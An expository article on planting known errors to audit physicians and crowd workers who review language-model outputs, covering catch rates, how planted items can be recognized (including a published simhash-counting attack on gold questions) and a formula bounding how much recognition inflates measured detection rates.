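# How expert reviewers recognize planted audit errors, and what that does to the audit

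## Planted errors as a check on expert reviewers

A planted error is a mistake that an auditor deliberately puts into material an expert is about to check, to see whether the expert finds it. Researchers have tested the referees of scientific journals this way for decades. Organizations that pay physicians, lawyers or scientists to review the output of language models (the systems behind chatbots) have a similar reason to plant errors, because they cannot easily tell whether the experts are reviewing it carefully.

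Suppose a company pays a physician to read several hundred answers that a language model gave to medical questions and flag every answer that contains a medical error. A researcher at the company, who has no medical training, wants to know how carefully he reads. Before she sends him the answers, she plants errors in some of them. For example, she changes the recommended course of amoxicillin for strep throat from ten days to two. Later she counts how many of the altered answers he flagged.

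The auditor plants errors because she cannot check the expert reviewer's ordinary verdicts. If he passes an answer about thyroid medication, she cannot tell whether the answer was sound or he was too tired to notice a mistake. When she has planted an error herself, she knows what it is and doesn't need medical knowledge to see whether he flagged it.

An altered answer of this kind is a *planted item*, which the auditor puts into the reviewer's work knowing what is wrong with it. Its error is a *planted error*. A *natural error* is one that arose in the real work, here a mistake that the model made on its own. The *catch rate* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer flags, and the *working detection rate* is the share of natural errors that he flags in ordinary work. The researcher wants the working detection rate, but she can compute only the catch rate because nobody has counted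 the natural errors in the batch.

Say the batch holds 400 answers, 20 of them altered, and the physician flags 17 of the 20 along with 34 others. His catch rate is 17/20, or 85%. Suppose all 34 other flags are right. If his working detection rate is also 85%, the model made 34/0.85 = 40 errors and he missed six. If he in fact finds only half of the natural errors, the model made 68 and he missed 34. The researcher has the same pile of flags in front of her either way. (She should also look at how much he flags overall, since a physician who flagged everything would have a catch rate of 100%.)

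*The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a scientific paper, and no reviewer found more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger experiment, in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three papers already accepted for publication and sent them to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer of the nine major errors. These catch rates are evidence of how often reviewers miss natural errors only to the extent that the inserted errors resemble the ones authors make.

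More recently, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write and test, proposes planted errors (which it calls "seeded faults") as a regular part of human oversight. The catch rate is meant to indicate both whether the reviewer can do the task unaided and whether he stays vigilant. The planted errors also give him practice, because they ensure there is something to find. Another indicator compares how often the reviewer overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate, on the reasoning that someone who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. This comparison needs no planted errors, but it does need a measured error rate, which the researcher in the medical case does not have.

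### How recent projects have checked their experts

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, ran a project close to the running case. Six medical experts judged four language models' answers to open-ended questions from Polish medical examinations. Each expert received 200 items, each with a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Every set included 15 control items, which the researchers used to measure agreement among the experts with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The researchers removed one expert as an outlier, losing 184 judgments, and the other five had a kappa of 0.921.

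That figure is high, but it measures only consistency. An expert who disagrees with five colleagues may be careless, or may be the only one who noticed something. Five experts would also agree very well if they all skimmed, matching the model's wording against the reference answer.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used second opinions to check expert ratings. Forty-five scientists, with no prior training or calibration session, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, and the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, was only 0.28 because the scientists called most criticisms correct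 and so would often agree by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance and came out at 0.82.

About 88% of the ratings in the main comparison were "correct", and this imbalance is a problem for an auditor whichever statistic she uses. A reviewer who marked every line "correct" without reading it would have matched a diligent colleague about as often as the scientists matched each other.

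Neither team describes its check as a planted error. Both relied on other experts, and so did *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project on medical language models. Its quality control accepted clinicians' annotations in batches and returned a batch for rework if fewer than 95% of the items in an audit sample qualified. This rule works only if the auditor can tell a qualified item from a bad one. Hiring that second expert is expensive and does not always settle the matter. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers 29,511 cases in which physicians graded model responses against written criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

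### Attention checks, open tests and real items with known answers

Several other devices look like planted errors and measure something else.

An attention check tests whether a participant is reading the questions. It is typically an instruction hidden among them, such as "Please select the first option", and passing it requires no knowledge of the subject. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study of how well people can tell right model answers from wrong ones, all 19 participants passed the attention checks, but their judgments were right only 84% of the time in one setting and 81% in the other. A physician could likewise pass every attention check in a batch and still overlook a dangerous dose.

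Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this difference with 90 paid annotators recruited through Prolific, who chose between pairs of model responses. Some annotators got instructed checks, while others got golden questions, which look like the rest of the work but have answers known with high confidence. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items than those who missed any, and this gap was wider than the one between annotators who passed and failed the instructed checks. Because the annotators were crowd workers expressing preferences, the result suggests only that the effect would plausibly run in the same direction for physicians looking for medical errors.

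A proficiency test is usually open, meaning that the reviewer knows it is a test. A physician might mark fifty answers that other physicians have already marked, and try to do well, so the result shows what he can do. A planted error is normally part of a *blind test*, which the reviewer takes for real work. The researcher uses it to learn what the reviewer does in ordinary conditions, such as late in the afternoon with 200 answers to go. The same altered answer could be used in either kind of test, since the difference is whether the reviewer believes he is being tested.

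The researcher could also leave the model's answers unaltered and find out independently which ones are wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) shows how much work this can take. Five language models answered questions drawn from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians rated the answers to a core of 200 questions, and two physicians rated each of the rest, with an additional rating where those two reached no consensus. If the researcher slipped answers labelled this way into the physician's batch, any errors in them would be natural rather than imitated. But she would first need a panel to label the answers, and she would probably also drop the items on which the panel split, which are likely to be the hard ones.

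The golden questions in Liu and colleagues' experiment are real items. They used a reward model, a program trained to predict which response people will prefer, to select the pairs of responses where its prediction was most certain. On most of the datasets they examined, human labels matched the model's prediction for over 90% of the items in the most certain tenth. That is good agreement, but a few golden questions may still have disputable official answers.

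### The three premises

To get from "he flagged 17 of my 20 errors" to "he finds about 85% of the model's errors", the researcher needs three premises.

1. The planted error is truly an error.
2. It is about as hard to find as natural errors are.
3. The reviewer treats planted and real items alike.

The first can fail in a way that an untrained auditor will not notice. If she had shortened the amoxicillin course from ten days to five, she would have written something that some countries' guidelines accept, and she would have scored the physician's correct silence as a miss. Researchers who write medical falsehoods have them checked. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds misleading sentences to medical questions to see whether language models fall for them. Fourteen clinicians from seven countries audited a sample of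 89 tasks. They scored, among other things, whether each inserted sentence was clearly false and whether it was clinically plausible, and they could flag insertions that were true or defensible. The average quality score was 1.76 out of 2. It is therefore possible to write falsehoods that mostly satisfy clinicians, but clinicians were needed to confirm this, and these falsehoods were meant to mislead models, not human reviewers.

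The second premise concerns how hard the errors are to catch. A physician may spot a planted error, such as two days of antibiotics instead of ten, at a glance. A natural error may be a standard dose recommended for a patient whose poor kidney function was mentioned three paragraphs earlier, and to catch that the physician has to keep the whole case in mind. Wanting to be certain that a planted error is wrong makes this worse, because the errors a layperson can be surest about tend to be blatant and therefore easy to find. Golden questions selected for certainty have the same weakness.

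Liu and colleagues' mathematical model shows where the third premise enters. Each annotator has a commitment level θ between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, he judges an item properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. The company cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from his answers to the golden questions. This estimate is informative about the rest of his work only because the same θ applies to both, which is why Liu and colleagues require golden questions to share the format and distribution of ordinary ones. If he can tell them apart, he can have a different commitment level for each, θ(planted) and θ(ordinary), and the company has estimated only θ(planted).

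The annotator may have a motive to let them differ. In the same model, the company pays a bonus for passing the check, and the annotator weighs the bonus against the effort. As the number of golden questions grows and the check becomes more precise, he reduces his effort towards the minimum needed to pass, even though he can't tell which questions are golden. If he could tell, he could save far more effort.

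A *signature* is any feature that a reviewer can perceive and that is more common in planted items than in real ones, such as a sentence whose style doesn't match the sentences around it. *Recognition* is the reviewer's belief, right or wrong, that an item is planted. *Gaming* is deliberately using recognition to score well on planted items while working less carefully on the rest. Recognition can break the premise even without gaming, for instance if the physician slows down in good faith whenever something looks odd to him.

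A planted error should be as hard to catch as a natural one, and the reviewer should read the answer containing it as he reads any other. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a researcher copies a subtle dosing error from a pharmacology textbook and types it into the answer in her own words, the error is as hard to catch as any natural one, but the change of style may prompt the physician reviewing it to look twice. If she writes a tenfold overdose and he attributes it to the model, he has read the answer exactly as he reads the others, but the error was too easy to catch.

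### The expertise gap

In the medical case, the *expertise gap* threatens equal treatment. This is the difference in domain knowledge between the reviewer and whoever wrote the planted error. The researcher can change only what she can see, mostly numbers, drug names and the word "not". But the physician has read hundreds of the model's answers and has a sense of the kinds of mistakes it makes.

In Lasik and colleagues' project, for example, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which the experts and an automated judge had disagreed. Some answers used real medical terms in ways that did not fit their accepted meaning. Others addressed the question but then added something unnecessary and wrong. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, where a poor grasp of a subfield's methodological conventions was one of the main sources of incorrect criticisms.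 Someone who does not know the conventions will have trouble planting errors that break them believably.

This evidence makes recognition likely but does not measure it. Natural errors can also be crude. The senior physician found answers with medical terms that do not exist, some of them half Polish and half English, so a reviewer who took every crude mistake for a plant would often be wrong. The gap is a problem when the auditor's mistakes are crude in a different way from the model's, and she would struggle to tell whether they are. With medical training she could write better ones, but she could also judge many of the physician's verdicts herself and would have less need to plant errors.

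## How an expert comes to recognize a planted error

A physician can suspect that an answer was planted without knowing how the audit works. They only need to notice a telltale pattern and connect it with being tested.

The rarer a signature is in real answers, the more strongly it suggests that an answer was planted. In the batch of 400 answers, 20 are altered, so an answer picked at random has a 5% chance of being planted. Suppose that 12 of the altered answers contain a number that contradicts something else in the answer, and that 8 of the 380 real answers do too. An answer with such a contradiction then has a 12/20, or 60%, chance of being planted. If the model makes this kind of error more often, and 38 real answers contain one, the chance falls to 12/50, or 24%, even though the researcher's alterations are the same.

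### Signatures in content, handling and statistics

The researcher can leave a signature in the *content* of an answer, meaning its words. The error may be one that neither a practitioner nor a language model would make. If she replaces the antibiotic for strep throat with a thyroid hormone, the physician will struggle to think of any way the mistake could have arisen. A changed number may clash with the rest of the text, for instance if she shortens the course of amoxicillin from ten days to two but overlooks a later sentence that tells the patient to keep going for the full ten days. Or the wording shifts, because the model writes "twice daily" throughout and she types "2x a day". (Airport screeners may meet a visual version of this, since software that inserts weapons into X-ray images can leave artifacts.)

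Signatures in the *handling* come from the way an answer reaches the reviewer. Suppose the researcher edits her 20 answers in a word processor and pastes them back. Their quotation marks are now curly while all the others are straight, or their bullet points are gone. If the physician works in a shared spreadsheet, its edit history may list the 20 rows the researcher changed by hand. If an automatic export delivers the real answers every night and the researcher adds hers the next morning, their later arrival makes them suspect.

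*Statistical* signatures show only across several answers. The physician may see the same answer about strep throat three times in a month, because the researcher has only a few altered answers and reuses them. He may notice that some answers have one glaring mistake and are otherwise flawless, while the model's own wrong answers tend to have several mistakes or be only arguably wrong. How easy an error is to spot can also be a clue. If natural errors range from blatant to barely detectable and the planted ones are all blatant, a blatant error is more likely than a subtle one to be planted, even if the model could easily have made it.

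Instructed checks, such as "Please select the first option", are an extreme case because the instruction itself reveals that the item is a check. Liu and colleagues consider them easier to identify than golden questions for this reason. That is plausible, but their experiment did not measure how well annotators could identify the checks.

### An altered dose beside a natural error

Here is an invented example. A 74-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease asks how to take a new blood-pressure drug. The drug does not exist, so suppose the following about it. It comes in tablets of 5 mg and 10 mg, treatment starts at 5 mg once a day, and nobody should take more than 20 mg. It can also raise the level of potassium in the blood, which is dangerous, so a patient with poor kidney function needs a blood test within two weeks of starting. A language model answers:

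> Take one 5 mg tablet each morning. If your blood pressure is still high after a month, your doctor may raise the dose to 10 mg. Do not take more than 20 mg a day. This medicine can raise your potassium, so have it checked at your next yearly blood test.

The last sentence contains a natural error, since this patient cannot safely wait a year, but the researcher does not know that. To plant an error she can be sure of, she looks up the starting dose and changes "5 mg" in the first sentence to "50 mg".

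The physician reads "one 50 mg tablet" and knows that there is no such tablet. He then reads that the doctor may "raise" the dose to 10 mg, which would be a cut, and that the patient should not exceed 20 mg, which a single 50 mg tablet already does. He may also know enough about language models to find the pattern odd. A model writes an answer from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so if it had produced the 50 mg itself, it would probably have raised the dose to 100 mg. One wrong number among sentences that only make sense with the right one suggests that someone changed the number and left the rest alone. He has several reasons to suspect a planted error, but he can't be certain, because people sometimes mistype doses by a factor of ten and a model might reproduce such a slip.

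The advice about potassium gives him none of these reasons. It is fluent, consistent with the rest of the answer, and suitable for most people who take the drug. He will notice the error only if he remembers the kidney disease from the question and knows what the drug can do to someone who has it. If he does notice it, he will assume the model made it.

Because he flags whole answers, a single flag covers both errors. Suppose he sees the 50 mg, flags the answer and moves on. The researcher counts a catch, and neither of them learns that he would have approved the advice about potassium. She would also count a catch if he had overlooked the 50 mg and flagged the answer because of the potassium advice. To tell these cases apart, she would have to ask him to mark the words that are wrong.

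She might reread her alteration, notice the contradiction and repair it by multiplying the other doses by ten. The answer would then give a starting dose of 50 mg, an increase to 100 mg and a maximum of 200 mg. An attentive layperson would find nothing odd in it. The physician would still know which tablets exist, and he might wonder how the model got three doses wrong by exactly the same factor.

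### What takes medical knowledge and what does not

A good proofreader could have spotted the contradiction in the first version of the altered answer, and could also spot curly quotation marks, a repeated answer, or a few files that arrive at an odd hour. The researcher needs no medical training to check for these herself before she sends out the batch. But it takes medical or pharmaceutical knowledge to know which tablets exist, or to judge that no practitioner would make a particular mistake. She lacks that knowledge, so she cannot check her own work for signs of this kind.

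Some signatures take both expertise and attention to notice. The physician needs medical knowledge to find the smaller errors in real answers, but then he only has to count to notice that planted answers contain exactly one clear error. He can tell that planted errors are unusually easy to catch only if he also catches enough harder errors to compare.

Familiarity with the model also matters, and a physician gains it by reading many of the model's answers and understanding what is wrong with them. A specialist who joined the project last week may therefore be worse at recognizing a planted error than a general practitioner who has reviewed 5,000 answers, even if the specialist knows more medicine.

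The expertise gap mainly explains why an error's content can show that it was planted. If a cardiologist wrote the errors and the same researcher pasted them in, the content might show no sign of planting, but the quotation marks would still be curly.

### How reviewers learn the signatures

A feature such as a curly quotation mark means nothing to a reviewer until he has learned that it goes with planted items. The auditor often teaches him this herself. Suppose the researcher writes to the physician that he missed an error in answer 212. She has no medical training, so she could hardly have found a natural error there, and he can conclude that she planted it. He can now go back to answer 212 and study what a planted answer looks like. After ten such messages he has ten labelled examples, and he may pick up what they have in common without setting out to. (An auditor can withhold this feedback,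 at the price of not correcting the reviewer.)

Crowdsourcing platforms, where companies pay many people to do small tasks online, can give the same kind of feedback automatically. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) ran an experiment on a platform that notified workers as soon as they missed a golden question and showed them the correct answer. A worker who answers a golden question correctly gets no notification, so he learns which questions are golden from his mistakes.

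An expert who has learned that an answer was planted can recognize it when it is reused. If answer 212 appears again in next month's batch, he will remember it and won't need a general idea of what planted answers look like.

Reviewers can also compare notes. Suppose the researcher has 40 altered answers and gives each physician 20 of them, chosen at random. Any two physicians would then have 10 in common on average (20 × 20/40). If she sends each real answer to only one physician, any answer that both have seen must be planted. If the project also gives reviewers shared items to measure agreement, as the Polish examination project did, overlap no longer proves that an answer was planted, but it still narrows the search. If one physician had the altered version of an answer and another had the original, they could compare the two and see exactly which number she changed. Checco and colleagues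 point out that crowd workers already use web forums to tell each other which jobs are worth doing and what they pay per hour.

All this takes some effort, but penalties make it worthwhile. In the case above, 50 answers contain a contradictory number and only 12 of them are planted. If the physician spends an extra two minutes on each, 76 of the 100 minutes go to answers that nobody planted. The extra time is still worth it to him if his catch rate decides whether the company renews his contract. Checco and colleagues reason similarly about crowd workers. A false alarm only makes a worker take a little extra care on one question, while a gold question that he fails to recognize can damage his score on the platform, so he will prefer a warning system that is too sensitive to one that misses gold questions.

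### An attack based on counting

Checco, Bates and Demartini designed an attack that lets crowd workers automatically compare what they have seen. They described it in *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018) and extended the work in their 2020 paper. They did not observe workers using the attack, and they left open whether workers would.

The attack works because gold questions are expensive. Expert editors usually write the answers, so a company can afford only a small set and has to reuse it to test every worker. The platform that Checco and colleagues studied, then called Figure Eight, sent each ordinary question to three workers by default. A gold question goes to many more, so workers who pool the questions they have seen can identify it by counting how many of them received it.

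1. A worker installs a browser plug-in. When he opens a page of tasks, the plug-in removes whatever identifies him and splits the page into separate questions.
2. The plug-in turns each question into a *simhash*, a short string of bits computed from fragments of the text. Two texts that differ in only a few words have simhashes that differ in only a few bits.
3. It sends the simhashes to a server, together with the number of the job. It sends neither the text of the questions nor the worker's answers.
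4. The server groups simhashes that are nearly identical, treats each group as one question, and counts how often the colluding workers have reported it.
5. It fits two bell curves to these counts, one for the ordinary questions, which have low counts, and one for the gold questions, which have higher counts. It then calculates how likely each question is to belong with the gold ones, and the plug-in displays the result.

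The system gives no warnings until it has at least 30 reports and two curves describe the counts better than one. Each worker can choose how high the probability must be before the plug-in marks a question.

To test whether this could work, Checco and colleagues modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. Each worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then gets pages of ten questions, one of them gold. Once 50 workers have started, each gold question has appeared an average of five times in the quizzes alone (50 × 10/100), while no ordinary question has gone to more than three people. Checco and colleagues put the probability of recognizing a gold question at this stage above 99.9%. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that every worker completes the same number of pages and that every report of a question is identical. In the model, the attack fails when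 gold questions make up more than 16% of the job and the average worker answers 30 questions. The probability of recognition is then below 20% even after a quarter of the work is done.

They then replayed the attack on the logs of two real jobs, in which workers had classified sentences from political texts by policy area and by position between left and right. The first log contained 29,594 judgments by 336 workers on 2,700 questions. An unusually high share of the questions, 12.4%, were gold, and ten workers had answered each ordinary question. As a result, the number of judgments per question overlapped between gold and ordinary questions. The researchers also thinned this log to simulate jobs with fewer gold questions and fewer judgments. The second log contained 76,183 judgments by 230 workers on 13,371 questions, 4.3% of them gold, with five judgments per question. In both jobs, the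 gold questions looked like the others in design and structure.

The replay assumed that every worker colluded and spent time only on the questions that the plug-in marked. Workers gave the same answers as in the log to the gold questions it marked and guessed on those it missed.

Average accuracy stayed above 70% in every version, the level below which the platform would have rejected a worker. In the first job, where gold questions were scarce or few workers judged each ordinary question, workers needed only a fifth of the original time once the system had collected enough reports, because they answered about two questions in ten and ignored the rest. In the second job, they saved about half their time, and their accuracy fell by 4%. The savings depend on how many workers take part. If only 10% collude, the system collects no more reports over the whole job than it would in the first tenth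 of the job with full collusion, and the time saved is negligible.

#### Randomization and generated questions

The platform already chose gold questions at random and never showed the same one twice to the same worker. This stops workers from recognizing a question they have seen before, but it doesn't reduce the total number of times each question is shown, because a small set still has to serve everybody. Checco and colleagues also tried always serving the gold question that workers had seen least so far. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and time by seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the set is small, random selection spreads the questions about as evenly as this rule does.

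A larger set of gold questions would help but is expensive. They estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to what the company had already spent on crowd workers.

A program could also generate gold questions from a few originals, so that no two workers see quite the same one. Both papers claim that the attack would still work, because variants of one question have similar simhashes and the server counts them together. That would hold for an arithmetic question with different numbers, and presumably for a medical answer in which only the dose varies. But Checco and colleagues argued this from the way simhashes work and did not test it, because the gold questions in their logs were fixed. They also concede that gold questions that always differ enough to have distant simhashes "would be an ideal solution".

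Liu and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when they recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because they say having too few makes an attack more likely. The job modelled above had a hundred and was still vulnerable. The number of gold questions matters less than how often each one appears compared with an ordinary question.

#### What workers did with the warnings

The time savings in the replay follow from the assumption that workers would skip any question the plug-in did not mark. Checco and colleagues tested this assumption in a separate experiment with 244 workers, who read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Every page had five questions, one of them gold. One group worked without the plug-in, a second saw a warning on every gold question, and a third saw unreliable warnings.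 The researchers set the warnings themselves instead of relying on counting.

For the first three pages, workers with perfect warnings seemed to be testing the plug-in. After that they spent more time on the marked questions and less on the others, while their total time stayed about the same. Even so, they got 92.3% of the unmarked questions right after the third page, against 63.6% in the group without warnings. Checco and colleagues suggest that workers may have found the job less stressful when they knew where the tests were. However, the gap overstates the benefit of the warnings, because the group without them did unusually badly. Workers in a pilot run had averaged 89.7% on the ordinary questions without any plug-in. Workers with unreliable warnings behaved much like those with none.

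These workers recognized the planted items but did not game them, at least not in a way that hurt the rest of their work. They also knew the plug-in came from the people who set the task, which may have kept them careful.

The attack shows that planted items can be recognizable even if their content is perfect. It is not evidence about expertise, because the server never interprets the questions and would work equally well on questions in a language that none of the workers could read. The attack also needs a crowd, because it works by counting repeats, so one physician working alone on 400 different answers could not use it. Expert panels are usually small, like the six medical experts in the Polish project, but if the researcher reuses a handful of altered answers across a panel, its members can find them by talking to each other.

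### What is known about experts

A search turned up no study that measured how often expert annotators of model outputs recognize planted errors, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from physicians in other situations.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), 90 physicians each read four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and described any abnormalities. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence into one of the reports. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, beginning "Don't blink, don't even blink". For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, which is ordinary medical language but does not belong in a report on a scan. Of the physicians given the television line, 75.0% noted it, compared with 21.7% of those given the eye examination finding.

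This fits the idea that an insertion stands out more when its language is foreign to the field, as a layperson's wording might be. But neither sentence was a medical error of the kind an auditor would plant, and a line from a television series is far stranger than "2x a day". Recognition as defined here also requires the physician to conclude that someone put the sentence there deliberately. One physician called it a typo, another wrote "What??", and Kates and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had guessed the purpose of the study.

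Training made no clear difference. Senior physicians noticed the sentence in 60.7% of cases and residents in 43.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Knowing there was something to find seems to have mattered more. In a pilot run, colleagues whom the researchers asked to look for inserted text found it readily. A physician who knows that the company plants errors resembles those colleagues more than the 90 participants.

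Experts can recognize a planted error by its content only if they notice it, and often they do not. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 journal reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, in what appears to be the *BMJ* experiment described earlier.

Health researchers use something closer to a planted item: standardized patients, people who pose as patients and follow a script so that researchers can observe how a clinician treats them. In three reports covered by *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, clinicians realized that the patient was not genuine only about 3% of the time. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, reports a rate of zero because no doctor voiced suspicion. That measure is weak because a doctor may suspect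 something without saying so.

These low rates show that people who are not physicians can pass unrecognized by physicians. The Chinese study excluded medical students from the role because their knowledge might have influenced the doctors. But the performers did not invent their own symptoms. In the three reports from the review, experts had checked the scripts and the patients were experienced actors. In China, a team that included medical experts trained the performers for a week. The researcher who changes 5 mg to 50 mg has had no help from experts. She also sends the same physician 20 altered answers in a single batch, so he has far more opportunity to notice what they have in common than a doctor who sees an actor once.

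## What the catch rate measures when planted errors are recognized

If the physician notices something odd about an answer that the researcher has altered, whether this distorts the catch rate she measures depends on what he does next. He might respond in any of four ways, and not always in the same way.

1. The oddity leads him straight to the error. He sees that "one 50 mg tablet" clashes with the rest of the answer and flags it, without reading any harder than usual. He may not even think of a test.
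2. He suspects a test and looks harder. A curly quotation mark catches his eye, so he rereads the answer slowly and finds an error he would otherwise have missed. He reads all the other answers as he always has.
3. He recognizes the planted item and works as usual. He may think that every answer deserves the same attention, or he may realize that this one was a test only after flagging it.
4. He saves his effort for the answers he suspects and skims the rest, because he thinks nobody can check those.

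A physician who saves his effort for cases that look planted is gaming the audit. One who follows an oddity to the error, or looks harder in good faith, is not gaming it, but he also finds a larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones, so his catch rate also overstates the share of natural errors he finds.

Kates and colleagues inserted a *Doctor Who* line into a radiology report, an oddity that readers find without extra effort. The researchers attribute this to "cognitive conspicuity", meaning that information that stands out is more likely to capture attention. Noticing such a line is therefore weak evidence that someone read the surrounding findings carefully. Most of the physicians who noticed an inserted sentence just underlined, circled or copied it, and only one mentioned contacting the radiology department.

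Physicians also appear to do better work when they suspect a test. Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, sent each of 56 residents two actors posing as problem drinkers and later asked the residents whether they had spotted them. The residents had detected the actor on 45 of 104 visits, and they scored substantially higher on those visits. The same resident also did better with a detected actor than with an undetected one, so the difference does not arise only because better doctors spot more actors. Kahan and colleagues conclude that lack of skill does not fully explain why physicians handle alcohol problems poorly.

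Thorough questioning could partly be a cause of detection rather than a result of it. A resident who questions a patient thoroughly has more chances to notice that the patient "did not act like a drinker", which was one of the most common reasons for detection. Another common reason was that the actor came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients, which a resident could notice before asking anything.

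### How far the catch rate can exceed the working detection rate

The formula in this section is an original derivation and does not come from a published source. It needs four quantities:

- r is the probability that the physician takes a planted error for a plant.
- f is the probability that he takes a natural error for a plant.
- h is the share of errors he finds in answers he suspects.
- d is the share of errors he finds in all other answers.

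Assume for now that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find at each level of effort. The catch rate C and the working detection rate D are then

C = rh + (1 − r)d

D = fh + (1 − f)d

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

C − D = (r − f)(h − d).

Suppose r = 0.5, f = 0.05, h = 0.95 and d = 0.4. Out of 200 planted errors, the physician suspects 100 and finds 95 of them. He finds 40 of the other 100, so his catch rate is 135/200, or 67.5%. Out of 400 natural errors, he suspects 20 and finds 19 of them. He finds 152 of the other 380, so his working detection rate is 171/400, or 42.75%. The researcher would report that the physician finds about two thirds of the model's errors when he misses more than half. The two rates differ by 24.75 percentage points, which matches the formula, 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.

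The gap is zero if r = f, because the physician then suspects planted and natural errors equally often, or if h = d, because he then works equally well whether or not he suspects anything. The gap can also be negative, which means the catch rate is too low. This happens if the researcher's errors are subtle and the physician mistakes the model's crudest blunders for plants, so f is larger than r. It also happens if he recognizes plants but doesn't flag them because no patient will read them.

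f is a share of the natural errors, not of all real answers, so it is easy to miscalculate. In the batch described earlier, 12 of the 20 altered answers and 8 of the 380 real ones contained a contradictory number. If the physician suspects exactly those answers, r is 12/20 = 0.6. If the model made 40 errors in the real answers, including these 8 contradictions, f is 8/40 = 0.2 and r − f is 0.4. Dividing 8 by 380 instead would give an f of about 0.02 and a difference of 0.58, which is wrong because most of the 380 answers contain no error for him to find.

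The next table compares three physicians who each suspect half of the planted errors and 5% of the natural ones.

| Response to a suspected plant | h | d | Catch rate | Working detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Looks harder, reads the rest as usual | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 61.75% |
| Looks harder, skims the rest | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 42.75% |

The physician who looks harder in good faith sometimes takes a natural error for a plant, so he finds slightly more natural errors than the one who works as usual. His catch rate is misleading, but his work has not suffered. The gamer finds far fewer natural errors than either, yet he has a higher catch rate than the physician who works as usual.

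The formula also covers the physician who isn't gaming the audit but follows oddities to the error, if r and f are the shares of planted and natural errors that have such an oddity beside them. Suppose half of the planted errors and 5% of the natural ones contradict a number elsewhere in the answer. If he reads everything with the same care and finds 95% of these errors and 40% of the others, his catch rate and working detection rate are the same as the gamer's.

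#### When planted errors are also easier to find

The formula assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard, but an untrained auditor will often plant errors that are easier. To allow for this, h and d each need two values, one for planted errors and one for natural errors. The gap then has three parts:

C − D = (r − f)(h(natural) − d(natural)) + r(h(planted) − h(natural)) + (1 − r)(d(planted) − d(natural))

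The first part comes from the reviewer recognizing planted errors. The other two come from the difference in difficulty, one for the planted errors he suspects are planted and one for those he does not.

If natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, the reviewer might still find 95% of the planted errors he suspects and 40% of the others, but only 85% of the natural errors he suspects and 30% of the others. With r still at 0.5 and f at 0.05, his catch rate is still 67.5%, while his working detection rate falls to 32.75%. Recognition accounts for 24.75 points of the 34.75-point gap, and the planted errors being easier to find accounts for the other 10.

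The researcher would have to fix these problems separately. If planted errors were harder to catch than natural ones, the added difficulty could cancel out the effect of recognition, and the catch rate would be right by luck.

### How different planted and natural errors look

The difference r − f cannot be larger than the difference between planted and natural errors that the physician can perceive. Statisticians measure this kind of difference with the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If there are only a few possible outcomes, it can be calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome.

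Suppose that the physician can sort errors into three groups by the features he perceives:

| What he perceives | Planted errors | Natural errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contradictory number | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| A shift in wording, but no contradiction | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Neither | 20% | 75% | −55 points |

The total variation distance is (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55. If he suspects only errors with a contradictory number, r − f is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If he also suspects shifts in wording, r rises to 0.8 and f to 0.25, so r − f reaches 0.55. If he suspects everything, both are 1 and the difference is 0. No rule based on these groups can do better than 0.55, because the distance is the largest difference for any event, and his suspecting an error is an event. Following a hunch half of the time doesn't help either, since it averages the results of two rules.

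This limits the gap between the two rates. When planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch, C − D cannot exceed 0.55 × (h − d), which is about 30 percentage points if h is 0.95 and d is 0.4. If the researcher reduced the distance to 0.05, recognition could add at most five percentage points to the catch rate, however hard the physician tried to game it.

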